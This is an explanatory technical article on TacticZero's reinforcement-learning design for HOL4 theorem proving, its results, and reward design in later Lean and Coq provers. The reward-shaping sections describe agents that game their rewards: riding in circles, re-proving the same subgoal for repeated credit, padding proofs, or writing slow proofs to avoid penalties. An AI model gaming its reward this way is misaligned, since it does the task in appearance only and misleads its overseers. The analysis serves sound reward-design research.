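The third network, V_arg, chooses the tactic's arguments one at a time from a list of candidates. If the tactic needs theorems, the candidates are those that come before the goal in the library and belong to a theory that the goal mentions. (A theory in HOL4 is a named collection of definitions and theorems, such as the theory of lists.) Allowing only earlier theorems keeps the agent from proving a theorem with one of its own consequences. Allowing only theories that the goal mentions shortens the list, but it also rules out any proof that has to name a theorem from another theory.

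V_arg is an LSTM, a type of network that carries a memory from one step to the next. To choose argument number *l*, it takes the candidates' vectors *X*, the previous argument cₗ₋₁ and the memory hₗ₋₁. It returns a score for every candidate and an updated memory:

(scores, hₗ) = V_arg(cₗ₋₁, X, hₗ₋₁)

π(cₗ | s, g, t, c₁, …, cₗ₋₁) = softmax(scores)

The agent draws one candidate and uses it as the previous argument at the next step. At the first step, the chosen tactic fills that role, and the memory starts from the goal. In Wu and colleagues' 2020 pseudocode, the memory started from the tactic instead of the goal, so the goal could affect the arguments only through the list of candidates. The 2021 design makes more sense, since the theorems that help `simp` with one goal are often useless for another.

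Choosing in sequence also lets each argument depend on the ones before it. For example, Tuerk's proof about doubled lists needed both a theorem about lengths and one about arithmetic. Once the policy has picked the theorem about lengths, V_arg can give the arithmetic theorem a higher score than it would have had at the start.

The process stops after a fixed number of arguments, *L*. The 2020 talk suggested five. V_arg can't stop early, so `simp` gets a full list of theorems even when it needs none. DeepHOL's experiments suggested that a few useless theorems usually do little harm. A person can also remove them afterwards, as Wu and colleagues did before printing one of TacticZero's proofs.

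A rough calculation shows how much V_arg has to learn. If an untrained agent picked five theorems at random from 1,000 candidates, a particular theorem would appear in about one list in 200, and two particular theorems would appear together in about one list in 50,000. The agent would therefore almost never prove Tuerk's theorem the way Tuerk did.

`Induct_on` needs a term, which TacticZero chooses only from the variables in the goal. This is often enough. To prove that filtering a list by two conditions gives the same result in either order, TacticZero called `Induct_on` with the list *l*, then `rw` on each of the two cases. But some proofs use induction on a longer expression, such as the length of a list, which TacticZero can't supply.

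TacticZero also has no tactic for naming an object that a theorem says exists, such as the number 1 in the earlier example about *n* × *k* = *k*. In that example, it could still succeed by calling `metis_tac` with the theorem that 1 × *k* = *k*, from which `metis_tac` can derive the number. This workaround is much less likely to succeed when the missing expression is complicated. Wu and colleagues hope to let TacticZero construct terms freely in future work.

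### The policy as a whole

The probability of a complete action is the product of the probabilities of its parts:

π(a | s) = π(f | s) × π(t | s, g) × π(c₁ | s, g, t) × … × π(c_L | s, g, t, c₁, …, c_L₋₁)

Here *f* is the fringe and *g* is the first goal in it. The goal has no factor of its own because the agent always takes the first one. With invented numbers again, if the agent picks a fringe with probability 0.40, then `irule` with probability 0.30 and then a particular theorem with probability 0.05, the whole action has probability 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.006.

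This factorization makes a huge set of actions manageable. With 1,000 candidate theorems, there are 10¹⁵ ordered lists of five, counting repeats, which is too many for any network to score separately. V_arg can draw one list and calculate its probability with only five rounds of 1,000 scores.

Factoring the policy into a product also lets a single reward train all three networks. REINFORCE uses the gradient of ln π(a | s). The logarithm of a product is a sum, so this gradient splits into separate terms for V_goal, V_tactic and V_arg, each multiplied by the same return.

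The drawback is that the agent can't tell which of its choices caused a failure. If it picks a good fringe and the right tactic but a useless theorem, and the attempt fails, the update makes all three choices less likely. Successful attempts that include the good choices will make them more likely again, but this takes many attempts, and successes are rare when the target theorem is hard to prove.

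### Replaying old successes

Wu and colleagues found that the agent could prove a difficult theorem by accident and then need many more attempts to prove it again. The updates from those failed attempts could undo what it had learned from its one success.

The training program therefore stores the agent's successful proofs in a replay buffer. When the agent fails to prove a theorem that it has proved before, the program picks one of the five most recent proofs of that theorem, replays its steps and updates the networks as if the agent had just found it. TacticZero still learns without human proofs, because the stored proofs are all the agent's own.

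Replay departs from REINFORCE, whose formula averages over attempts made with the current policy. A stored proof comes from an older policy, and the program replays it because the current policy failed. Suppose the current policy would find this proof once in 1,000 attempts. The proper average would give it a weight of one in a thousand, but replaying it after every failure gives it almost as much weight as if the agent found it every time. Wu and colleagues do not use the standard correction, importance weighting, which multiplies each update by the ratio of the proof's probability under the current policy to its probability under the old one.

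The TacticZero paper argues that a replayed update still points in the direction of the ordinary gradient and differs only in size, as if the learning rate were different. This argument is reasonable for a single proof but weaker across many, because training adds the updates together, and changing the sizes of some can change the direction of the total. In practice, replay pulls the agent towards proofs it already has, even if better ones exist. The paper reports that replay still worked well, and lists a more principled form of it as future work.

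Replay also makes TacticZero more like DeepHOL than the label "reinforcement learning" suggests, since both train partly on stored proofs they found earlier. Unlike DeepHOL, TacticZero also learns from its failures.

### Training

Wu and colleagues collected 1,342 theorems from HOL4's core library that were known to be provable with the nine tactics. They randomly set aside 20% for testing and trained on the other 1,074. The agent sees only the theorems' statements. Because the nine tactics can prove every theorem in the set, the agent doesn't waste training time on impossible ones, but its success rate can't be read as a success rate for the whole library.

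HOL4 stops any tactic that runs for more than 0.1 seconds. This keeps attempts fast but rules out any proof with a slower step.

Besides the reward or penalty at the end of an attempt, the agent gets small rewards and penalties along the way for progress or the lack of it. The discount factor γ is 0.99. Wu and colleagues train the three networks with RMSProp, which scales each weight's adjustment according to the recent size of its gradients, at a learning rate of 0.00005.

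The 800 iterations of training took two weeks on one graphics processor, a Tesla P100, and one ordinary processor. In the 2020 experiment, an iteration meant one attempt at every theorem. If the same was true here, the agent made about 860,000 attempts, averaging 1.4 seconds each. Training took far less processor time than one run of DeepHOL's loop, which took 25 years, though DeepHOL worked with a much larger set of theorems.

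Two weeks is still a long time to wait to test a change to the design. Lamont and colleagues rebuilt TacticZero so that researchers could replace its parts separately, and their documentation, *TacticZero Experiments*, explains how to swap the networks that choose goals, tactics and arguments. Because a full training run of their version took about three weeks, they tested only two replacements for the original encoder.

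## TacticZero's results and which parts of its design mattered

TacticZero proved 132 (49%) of the 268 theorems that Wu and colleagues had set aside for testing. They compared it with three automatic provers, E, Vampire and Z3, which they called through HOL4's hammer. All four had ten seconds per theorem and the same candidate theorems to use as premises.

| Method | Test theorems proved, out of 268 |
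|---|---|
| TacticZero | 132 |
| E, Vampire and Z3 combined, with 128 selected premises | 112 |
| E, with every candidate as a premise | 68 |
| Vampire, with every candidate as a premise | 47 |
| Z3, with every candidate as a premise | 41 |
| One call to `metis_tac` with no premises | 13 |

The low score for `metis_tac` means few of the theorems were trivial. Wu and colleagues also ran breadth-first and depth-first searches that picked tactics and arguments at random, and these scored second lowest. The same kinds of search proved between 79 and 116 theorems when TacticZero's trained networks picked the tactics and arguments, so most of the agent's ability lies in those two choices.

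TacticZero and the combined hammers proved quite different sets of theorems. Of the 268 theorems, both proved 61, TacticZero alone proved 71, and the hammers alone proved 51. Together they proved 183, or 68%. The sets probably differ partly because only TacticZero can use induction.

The choice of theorems favored TacticZero. The test included only theorems that its nine tactics can prove, so it left out any that E could prove and those tactics could not. It did not leave out theorems that the hammers could not prove. On the other hand, the hammers' combined score counts a theorem if any of the three provers succeeded. The result shows that TacticZero is a useful addition to the hammers, but not that it would beat them on HOL4's library as a whole.

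### A shorter proof than the human one

One of TacticZero's proofs is much simpler than the proof in the library. The theorem, `EVERY2_DROP`, is about two lists of equal length whose elements match up in pairs, so that some relation *R* holds between the first elements, between the second elements, and so on. It states that if you drop the first *n* elements of both lists, the remaining elements still match up. TacticZero's proof reads:

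```
Induct_on 'n'
>- (strip_tac >> fs[])
>- (Induct_on 'l1'
    >- fs[]
    >- (rpt strip_tac >> fs[]))
```

`>-` introduces the proof of one subgoal, `>>` joins consecutive tactics, and `rpt` repeats a tactic. The first induction is on the number of elements to drop. If that number is zero, the lists don't change and `fs` finishes the case. Otherwise, the second induction splits on whether the first list, `l1`, is empty. An empty list has nothing to drop. For a non-empty list, dropping *n* + 1 elements is the same as removing the first element and dropping *n* from the rest, which the induction hypothesis covers.

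The human proof takes a longer route:

| Stage of the human proof | Main commands |
|---|---|
| Show that the two lists have the same length | `IMP_RES_TAC` with a theorem about lengths |
| Rewrite each list as its first *n* elements joined to the rest | `ONCE_REWRITE_TAC` with `TAKE_DROP`, used in both directions |
| Ask whether *n* is at most the length of the list | `Cases_on` |
| If it is, match up the two remaining parts | `metis_tac` with three theorems |
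| If it isn't, show that nothing remains of either list | an arithmetic procedure, then `fs` and `rfs` |

It has twelve commands and names seven library theorems, whereas TacticZero's, without its redundant arguments, has seven commands and names none.

TacticZero's proofs are sometimes longer than human ones. To show that if *a* is in a list, then *f*(*a*) is in the list produced by applying *f* to every element, the human author needed one command with one theorem, while TacticZero used five commands.

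### How much the learned search contributed

To measure what the learned choice of fringe adds, Wu and colleagues replaced it with fixed search orders and kept the trained networks for tactics and arguments. Every search had 50 steps per theorem. These are the main results:

| Search | Theorems proved | Average steps to find a proof | Average length of the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned choice of fringe | 132 | 11.72 | 5.00 |
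| Breadth-first, two best tactics per fringe | 116 | 15.85 | 3.10 |
| Always the newest fringe | 112 | 11.07 | 6.94 |
| Depth-first, best version | 96 | 9.71 | 6.21 |
| Breadth-first, three best tactics per fringe | 92 | 14.79 | 2.36 |
| Depth-first, worst version | 83 | 8.33 | 6.00 |

Breadth-first search finds only short proofs because it runs out of steps before it reaches long ones. With two tactics per fringe, the first four levels take 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 30 of the 50 steps. The other 20 cover only part of the fifth level, so no proof can be longer than five steps. With three tactics per fringe, the first three levels take 39 steps and the search stops partway through the fourth. This explains why considering an extra tactic lowered the score from 116 to 92.

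Some of TacticZero's proofs are well beyond this limit. Its proof that a function maps *s* onto *t* exactly when the image of *s* is *t* has ten commands. A full breadth-first search to that depth, with two tactics per fringe, would need 2,046 steps.

Depth-first search can reach long proofs, but in this experiment it could back up only one level at a time. If the first tactic was a mistake, the search could run out of steps before backing up far enough to replace it. The newest-fringe version never backs up, and keeps sampling tactics for the same fringe until one works.

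Wu and colleagues write that the learned search needs fewer steps than depth-first search, but in their own results it averages 11.72 steps, against 8.04 to 9.78 for depth-first search. These averages aren't a good measure of speed, because they include only the theorems that each search proved. A search that succeeds only on easy theorems will look fast.

A bigger problem is that the tactic and argument networks had trained alongside the learned choice of fringe. Several of TacticZero's published proofs begin with two or three `strip_tac` steps in a row. Those extra steps matter little when a proof can have up to 50, but they would use up two or three of the five levels available to breadth-first search. An agent trained with breadth-first search from the start might have learned to use `rw` instead, which can take a goal apart and simplify it in one step.

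Wu and colleagues did not train an agent with fixed search, so their experiment shows that TacticZero gets worse when a fixed search replaces its learned one after training, but not that learned search is better than fixed search. The fairest comparison is with the newest-fringe version, which also samples one tactic at a time and differs only in being unable to return to older fringes. Compared with that version, the learned choice of fringe added 20 theorems, or 7.5 percentage points.

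### The effect of the encoder

Changing how TacticZero represents formulas made a much bigger difference. Lamont and colleagues retrained TacticZero with each of two replacement encoders. The first was a graph network, which represents a formula as a graph with a node for each symbol and links from each function to its arguments, and repeatedly updates each node's vector using its neighbours' vectors. The second was a transformer, which processes the formula as a sequence of symbols.

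They used 1,185 of the original theorems, 948 for training and 237 for validation:

| Encoder | Training theorems proved at least once | Validation theorems proved in one attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Original autoencoder | 90.7% | 43.0% |
| Transformer | 96.8% | 63.3% |
| Graph network | 96.2% | 64.6% |

Lamont and colleagues suggest that the original encoder overfits, meaning it suits the training theorems but represents new ones badly. The drop from 90.7% to 43.0% exaggerates the overfitting, because the agent had hundreds of attempts at each training theorem and only one at each validation theorem. A better sign of overfitting is that the original encoder was only about six points behind the others in training but at least 20 points behind in validation.

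The original design scored 43.0% here, compared with 49% in Wu and colleagues' test. Lamont and colleagues trained it for 200 more rounds, which may have made the overfitting worse, and used a slightly different set of theorems. Still, the six-point gap is nearly as large as the gain from the learned choice of fringe, so that gain might be quite different in another training run. The gain from the new encoders is too large to attribute to variation between runs.

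It is less clear why the new encoders helped, because Lamont and colleagues changed both the architecture and the training task. The new encoders were trained on premise selection instead of on reproducing formulas.

The training task probably mattered more than the architecture. The two new encoders have very different architectures, but their scores differ by only about three theorems. The original autoencoder was also based on a transformer, but it did far worse than the transformer trained on premise selection.

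The formulas that each encoder treats as most similar support this explanation. Besides the subset example described earlier, Lamont and colleagues give these cases, among others:

| Formula | Nearest, graph network | Nearest, original encoder |
|---|---|---|
| s ∪ t = t ∪ s | s ∪ (t ∪ u) = (s ∪ t) ∪ u | s ∩ t = t ∩ s |
| diag(A) = diag(Aᵀ) | R = (Rᵀ)ᵀ | FINITE(POW s) ⇔ FINITE s |

The original encoder seems to group formulas by their shape, and the graph network seems to group them by their subject. In the first row, the graph network finds another law about unions, and the original encoder finds the same law for intersections. In the second row, the graph network finds another fact about transposes (written with a raised T), while the original encoder finds the unrelated fact that a set has finitely many subsets exactly when it is finite.

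Shape can help in a proof. The laws for unions and intersections have very similar proofs, so an agent could reasonably try the same tactics on both. But it needs different theorems as arguments, since facts about intersections rarely help with unions. The original encoder may therefore have hurt the choice of arguments more than the choice of tactics. This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't measure the two choices separately, and Lamont and colleagues picked these examples because they were revealing.

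The better encoders also weaken the claim that TacticZero learns without human proofs. Lamont and colleagues built the premise-selection data from the dependencies between theorems in HOL4's library, which record which theorems people used in their proofs. They left out the theorems that TacticZero would later try to prove, so the encoders couldn't memorize the premises used in those proofs. But they still learned from human proofs what kinds of theorems go together, and some of the 20-point gain may come from that.

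### Beyond the test theorems

Without the preselection, TacticZero's success rate could be much lower. In Wu and colleagues' earlier experiment on lists, the nine tactics could prove 198 of 444 theorems. If TacticZero proved 49% of those and none of the others, it would prove roughly 22% of the 444.

TacticToe did much better on unselected theorems, proving 56% in Gauthier's 2021 test. It could use every recorded tactic, whereas TacticZero has only nine. Wu and colleagues did not compare TacticZero with TacticToe, so it is unclear how the two would do on the same theorems with the same tactics.

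The random split between training and test theorems is another reason for caution. Libraries often contain groups of similar theorems, such as the laws for unions and intersections above. A random split can put one law in the training set and its counterpart in the test set, where the agent can repeat nearly the same proof. To test whether the agent can handle an unfamiliar subject, researchers could hold out whole theories, for example by training it on lists and testing it on sets.

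A separate software project would be an even harder test, because it brings its own definitions. Wu and colleagues planned to train TacticZero on projects such as CakeML, a HOL4-verified compiler for a version of the ML programming language. No published result for TacticZero on CakeML seems to have followed. The closest later results come from general-purpose coding agents working in other provers. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, Paraskevopoulou (2026) describes how one such agent wrote a correctness proof for part of a compiler in Rocq. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how several agents moved a verified C compiler to Lean in six weeks.

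Work on HOL4 itself was more modest. Wu's doctoral thesis, *Learning Systems for Interactive Theorem Proving* (2023), proposes solutions to two problems that arose from TacticZero. The first is efficiency, and the second is the cut-formula problem, which is how to come up with a useful intermediate statement that doesn't appear in the goal. The human proof of `EVERY2_DROP` introduces a simple one, that the list has at most *n* elements, then proves it with an arithmetic procedure and uses it. None of TacticZero's nine tactics lets the agent introduce its own statement this way.

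Other HOL4 tools help a person write a proof instead of automating all of it. *Proof Recommendation System for the HOL4 Theorem Prover* (2025) presents a transformer that suggests the next tactic based on the ones the user has already applied. Gauthier's version of TacticToe can return the most promising partial proof when its search fails, and the user can continue from the remaining goals. TacticZero could do the same with little change, since every fringe it builds is already a partial proof.

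## How rewards shape proof search

An agent rewarded only for finished proofs may earn very few rewards. In a 2020 experiment on lists by Wu and colleagues, random attempts proved about 42 of 198 provable theorems per round. On harder theorems, an untrained agent might fail thousands of times in a row, and REINFORCE cannot learn which steps were good from a series of identical failures. Designers therefore often add small rewards for apparent progress, such as solving a subgoal, a practice called reward shaping.

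Shaping can teach an agent the wrong behavior. In a well-known case from 1998, a simulated cyclist that earned rewards for moving towards its destination learned to ride in circles. It earned a reward on each approach and received no penalty for riding away.

### Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), its potential, which should be higher for states closer to success. A step from state *s* to state *s′* then earns an additional

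F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Moving to a better state earns a bonus, and moving back costs about as much, so riding in circles gains nothing. Ng and colleagues proved that adding F never changes which policies are best. They also proved that no other form of extra reward is safe in every environment.

The reason is that the potentials cancel. Over an attempt of *N* steps, the discounted extra rewards add up to

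γᴺ Φ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same for every attempt at a theorem, so it can't favor one policy over another. The final potential Φ(s_N) can, because the agent's actions determine where the attempt ends.

In *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ (2017) points out that the designer must set the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops, a condition Ng and colleagues had not considered. In Grześ's example, an agent can finish in a state with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, or in one with no reward and a potential of 1,000. At γ = 0.99, the shaped rewards are 109.9 and 990, so the agent learns to prefer the state with no reward. The condition also applies to attempts that run out of steps, as TacticZero's failed attempts do.

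The toy proof of p ∧ q ⇒ p ∧ q shows how the cancellation works. Suppose the potential is 0.2 once the agent has proved one of the two subgoals, and 0 before that and at the end of the attempt. The first `simp` then earns a bonus of 0.99 × 0.2 = 0.198. The second `simp` earns the reward for the proof minus 0.2, and after discounting, this deduction exactly cancels the bonus. If the agent never proves the second subgoal, it loses 0.002 on each wasted step and 0.2 on the last one, and after discounting, these losses also cancel the bonus.

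Potential-based shaping can still speed up learning. The return from step *t* becomes Gₜ − Φ(sₜ) instead of Gₜ. Subtracting a number that depends only on the current state leaves REINFORCE's average update unchanged, but it can make individual updates much less noisy. If Φ(s) is close to the return that the agent usually gets from *s*, a step becomes more likely only when the attempt goes better than usual.

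*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of slides about the theorem, presents the optimal value function as the ideal potential. This function gives the highest expected return achievable from each state. With this potential, if every tactic has a predictable result, the best action earns exactly 0 and a mistake brings a loss immediately instead of 40 steps later. Nobody has such a function for theorem proving, since computing it would require knowing which goals the agent could prove. A rough estimate is still safe to use, because a bad potential may slow learning but can't change which policy is best.

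### TacticZero's rewards

Wu and colleagues did not use a potential. They set fixed rewards for each kind of event, and changed them between the 2020 talk and the 2021 paper:

| Event | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proves the theorem | 5 | 5, or 15 for a theorem it has not proved more often than average |
| The attempt fails | no separate penalty | −5 |
| A tactic produces new subgoals | 0.1 | 0.1 |
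| A tactic solves a goal | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Anything else | −0.1 | −0.1 |

The discounted total of the small rewards depends on what the agent does along the way. If these rewards came from a potential, the total would be the same for every attempt at the same theorem. The next table compares the returns for several kinds of attempt, using the 2021 settings (50 steps and γ = 0.99) for both schemes and adding the failure penalty to the reward for the last step.

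| Attempt | 2020 | 2021, reward of 5 | 2021, reward of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The direct three-step toy proof | 5.20 | 5.20 | 15.00 |
| 49 useless steps, then a proof | −0.83 | −0.83 | 5.28 |
| 50 steps that only produce subgoals | 3.95 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| One subgoal solved 49 times, no proof | 7.80 | 4.74 | 4.74 |
| 50 useless steps | −3.95 | −7.01 | −7.01 |

The third row is 0.1 × (1 + 0.99 + … + 0.99⁴⁹) = 3.95. Under the 2020 rewards, an agent could get about three quarters of the return for a quick proof just by producing subgoals. Wu and colleagues say they added the failure penalty to discourage this kind of irrelevant progress. The penalty cuts the return to 0.89.

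Even with the penalty, an agent that finds a proof on its last step, after 49 useless ones, earns less than an agent that only produces subgoals, unless the theorem carries the larger reward of 15.

The fourth row is possible because TacticZero keeps its old fringes. After `strip_tac`, the agent can prove p ⇒ q ⇒ p with `simp`, go back to the fringe where that goal is still open, and prove it again. Wu and colleagues argue that repeating a tactic on the same goal eventually changes nothing and so incurs a penalty of 0.1. This is true if the agent keeps working on the newest result, but going back to an older fringe restores the goal. Under the rules in the paper, each repetition adds another copy of the same fringe and earns another 0.2. The program may have checked for duplicates, though the paper doesn't mention it. If it didn't, this loop would have earned more in 2020 than proving the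 theorem, and in 2021 only slightly less than a quick proof of an easy theorem.

There is no sign that TacticZero fell into this loop. REINFORCE can only encourage behavior that the agent happens to try, and the 2020 agent did learn to prove theorems. After 1,000 rounds of training, it proved 149 of the 198 theorems per round, compared with 42 for random attempts. However, the preprint of the 2021 paper compares search orders but not rewards, so it is unclear how much the small rewards helped or whether the failure penalty mattered.

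### Rewards for better finished proofs

Later experiments with language models do compare rewards. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Leanabell-Prover-V2*, trained models that write a complete Lean proof, read Lean's error messages and revise the proof. Apart from a small reward for correct formatting, the main reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the result. In a side experiment, they gave successful proofs an additional reward based on one of three measures:

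- the number of tactics in the proof
- the average power of its tactics, taken from a fixed list that rates tactics such as `simp` by how much work they do
- the share of open goals that a tactic removes

They tested each version on MiniF2F, a benchmark of competition mathematics with 244 test problems, and allowed 32 attempts per problem:

| Model | Problems solved | Number out of 244 |
|---|---|---|
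| Starting model | 63.1% | 154 |
| Trained on success or failure only | 68.4% | 167 |
| With the tactic-count reward | 69.2% | 169 |
| With the tactic-power reward | 68.0% | 166 |
| With the goal-reduction reward | 67.2% | 164 |

The additional rewards changed the result by two, one and three problems. Ji and colleagues give no error bars for these runs, but they report a variation of half a percentage point, or about one problem, for another model with 32 attempts. Training the same model again would probably add more variation, so the experiment gives little reason to think any of the three rewards helped or hurt.

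The result for tactic count is also hard to interpret. Ji and colleagues write that fewer tactics often indicate a more elegant proof, but their formula sets the reward equal to the number of tactics. If the program followed the formula, the best score came from rewarding longer proofs.

The goal-reduction reward has a different problem. For each tactic it is

max(0, 1 − goals after / goals before)

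In the toy proof, `strip_tac` gets a reward of 0 because it turns one goal into two. The first `simp` gets 0.5 and the second gets 1. The formula gives no reward for splitting a goal, even when the proof depends on the split. TacticZero instead gives 0.1 for every split, useful or not. The number of open goals is a poor measure of progress, since two easy goals may be much closer to a proof than one hard goal.

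These rewards apply only to successful proofs. They can teach a model to prefer one finished proof to another, but they could not help with a theorem that the model never proves, and they don't address the long runs of failures that make learning slow. One advantage is that the model can't earn them without finishing a proof.

### Learning from the tactics in failed proofs

A failed proof often contains many valid steps. When Lean rejects a proof, it reports where the errors are, so a training program can find the tactics that worked. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, turned these reports into a score for every tactic:

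| Where the tactic appears | Score |
|---|---|
| In an accepted proof | 1 |
| In a rejected proof, before the first error | −0.05 |
| In a rejected proof, at or after the first error | −0.1 |

Every tactic after the first error gets the larger penalty, even if Lean reports no error in it. Kim and Yun call this first-error propagation. A language model writes a proof from left to right, so everything after an error builds on a step that failed.

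The training method, a version of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), compares several attempts at the same theorem. For each theorem, the model writes four proofs. Let *g* be 1 for an accepted proof and 0 for a rejected one, and let *m* be the average of *g* over the four. The method then computes two numbers, called advantages:

outcome advantage = (g − m) / standard deviation of g

tactic advantage = tactic's score − m

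A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write the same thing again, and a negative one makes it less likely. The outcome advantage applies to every token in the proof, where a token is a word or part of a word. The tactic advantage applies only to the first token of each tactic, which is usually part of the tactic's name, such as `intro` or `apply`, and largely determines what follows.

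Suppose Lean accepts one of the four proofs. Then *m* is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5, which gives these totals:

| Proof | First token of a tactic | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 1.5 + 0.75 = 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Rejected, before the first error | −0.5 − 0.30 = −0.80 | −0.5 |
| Rejected, at or after the first error | −0.5 − 0.35 = −0.85 | −0.5 |

The model gets almost the same signal for a valid tactic in a rejected proof as for a faulty tactic (−0.80 versus −0.85). In this example, most of the tactic advantage repeats whether the whole proof succeeded and puts more weight on the choice of tactic.

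The tactic scores matter more when all four proofs fail. The outcome advantage is then zero for every proof, so a model trained on outcomes alone learns nothing from the theorem. With tactic scores, the first tokens still get −0.05 for valid tactics and −0.1 for faulty ones, so both become less likely, but the faulty ones do so at twice the rate.

Both numbers are negative, so the model can't gain from filling a failed proof with valid but pointless steps. It could in principle gain from padding a successful proof, where every tactic scores 1. Kim and Yun found no sign of this, as average proof length stayed stable during training.

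### How much the tactic scores helped

Kim and Yun trained two models, STP-Lean and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, on 10,000 theorems. They tested them on MiniF2F and on ProofNet, a set of undergraduate problems with 186 in its test part. These are the percentages solved with 64 attempts per problem, with standard deviations:

| Rewards | STP-Lean, MiniF2F | STP-Lean, ProofNet | DeepSeek, MiniF2F | DeepSeek, ProofNet |
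|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 56.7 ± 0.2 | 19.1 ± 0.4 | 57.2 ± 0.2 | 17.7 ± 0 |
| Outcome only | 57.9 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.4 ± 0.4 | 17.6 ± 0.8 |
| Tactic scores only | 56.8 ± 0.6 | 17.9 ± 0.8 | 57.8 ± 1.0 | 17.6 ± 0.3 |
| Both | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 | 57.8 ± 0.4 | 18.5 ± 0.3 |

The largest gain in this table over outcome-only training is 1.3 percentage points, or about three problems, for STP-Lean on MiniF2F. With 32 attempts, its score rose from 55.7 ± 1.0 to 57.1 ± 0.8 on MiniF2F, and from 17.4 ± 0.6 to 18.6 ± 0.3 on ProofNet. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 gained 1.0 and 0.8 points.

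No single gap is convincing, but the combined rewards did better than outcome-only training in seven of eight comparisons and tied in the other, across both models, both benchmarks and both numbers of attempts. These comparisons aren't independent, because the results for 32 and 64 attempts come from the same trained models. Kim and Yun don't state how many runs the standard deviations cover. They report results from the final version of each model, so the standard deviations may reflect repeated testing but not repeated training.

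STP-Lean did worse when trained on tactic scores alone than on the combination. Kim and Yun suggest that tactic scores lack an overall objective. This can't be the whole explanation, because a tactic still scores 1 only if Lean accepts the complete proof. Another possible reason is that training on tactic scores alone directly adjusts only the first token of each tactic, so the model gets no direct signal about arguments, which are often the hardest part.

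Further tests on STP-Lean help to separate the parts of the method. All these results are for 64 attempts:

| Version | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 59.2 ± 0.5 | 19.0 ± 0.3 |
| Penalty of −0.1 for every tactic in a rejected proof | 58.7 ± 0.8 | 18.1 ± 0.6 |
| No first-error propagation | 58.2 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.3 |
| Tactic advantage on every token of the tactic | 57.8 ± 0.7 | 18.1 ± 0.8 |
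| Tactic advantage on the last token only | 57.5 ± 0.6 | 17.7 ± 0.5 |
| Later tactic rewards passed back to earlier tactics | 57.5 ± 0.2 | 18.6 ± 0.3 |
| No subtraction of the average *m* | 57.4 ± 0.7 | 18.3 ± 0.5 |

On MiniF2F, removing the distinction between valid and faulty tactics hurt performance the least, and with 32 attempts this version did slightly better than the full method. Moving the advantage away from the first token hurt performance more. This fits the calculation above, in which the tactic advantage mainly adds weight to the choice of tactic. On ProofNet, however, the distinction seemed to matter about as much as most of the other parts. The full method may also look better than it is if Kim and Yun chose it after seeing these test results.

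TacticZero uses discounted returns, which pass later rewards back to earlier steps. Kim and Yun found that this made training unstable. It also makes Lean's feedback less specific, because an early tactic gets credit or blame for everything the model writes afterwards.

### Valid steps and useful steps

Lean can check whether a tactic is valid, but not whether it helps. In one failed attempt at a problem from the 2019 International Mathematical Olympiad, Kim and Yun's model had to find every function *f* on the integers that satisfies

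f(2a) + 2f(b) = f(f(a + b))

for all *a* and *b*. The model substituted nine pairs of small numbers, simplified the results and called `omega`, a tactic for linear integer arithmetic. The call failed because the remaining goal was about an unknown function and all integers, which `omega` can't handle.

The substitutions were valid, so they got the smaller penalty even though the plan was hopeless from the start. A mathematician would have criticized the plan, but the training program put the larger penalty on the call to `omega`. TacticZero's reward for new subgoals has the same weakness, since a tactic can produce valid subgoals that don't help complete the proof.

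Kim and Yun relate their scores to Ng and colleagues' theorem. Their ideal potential is the probability that the model will complete the proof from its current position. It rises with each step that avoids an error and falls to zero at the first error. They regard their scores as a rough version of this pattern and do not claim that the theorem's guarantee applies.

It doesn't apply, because the same opening tactic scores 1 if the rest of the proof succeeds and −0.05 if it fails. A potential-based reward depends only on the states before and after the step, so it would be the same in both cases. Under the ideal potential, a valid step would usually earn a small bonus even in an attempt that later failed, whereas Kim and Yun penalize it.

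### The time limit as part of the reward

Training programs have to stop Lean if a proof takes too long to check, and the time limit affects what the model learns. Kim and Yun tried limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds per proof. The 5-second limit gave the worst results, because checking even fairly simple proofs often took longer. The program then treated correct proofs as failures and trained the model to avoid them.

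The 15-second limit gave the best overall balance, and 10 or 15 seconds sometimes did better than 30, the longest limit. Kim and Yun think the shorter limits encouraged the model to write concise proofs, which are less likely to contain errors. This is plausible, but they did not test it separately, for example by rewarding short proofs under a long time limit.

Their scores are slightly higher for slow proofs than for wrong ones. If checking takes too long, every tactic in the proof scores 0 instead of −0.05 or −0.1. A model that often fails could therefore reduce its penalties by writing proofs that are slow to check. TacticZero avoids this by giving a tactic that exceeds its 0.1-second limit the same 0.1 penalty as any other useless step.

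A time limit can only cause a correct proof to be rejected. A bug that made the proof checker accept a wrong proof would do more harm, because training would then teach the model to produce more proofs like it.

### Learning to estimate progress

In *QEDCartographer*, Sanchez-Stern, Varghese and colleagues trained a model to learn how far each goal in Coq is from a proof, instead of fixing rewards for progress in advance. They warn that hand-made rewards often lead a model to trigger the same reward repeatedly, which is the risk in TacticZero's design.

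QEDCartographer learns a value for each goal and multiplies the values when a proof has several goals left. Suppose a finished proof is worth 1, other steps earn nothing, and each step reduces the value by a factor of γ. A goal that needs *n* more steps has the value γⁿ. If two goals need three and four steps, the product is γ³ × γ⁴ = γ⁷, which accounts for all seven steps. The system can also learn from a subgoal it proved, even if the attempt failed elsewhere. AlphaProof similarly uses the depth of the remaining proof.

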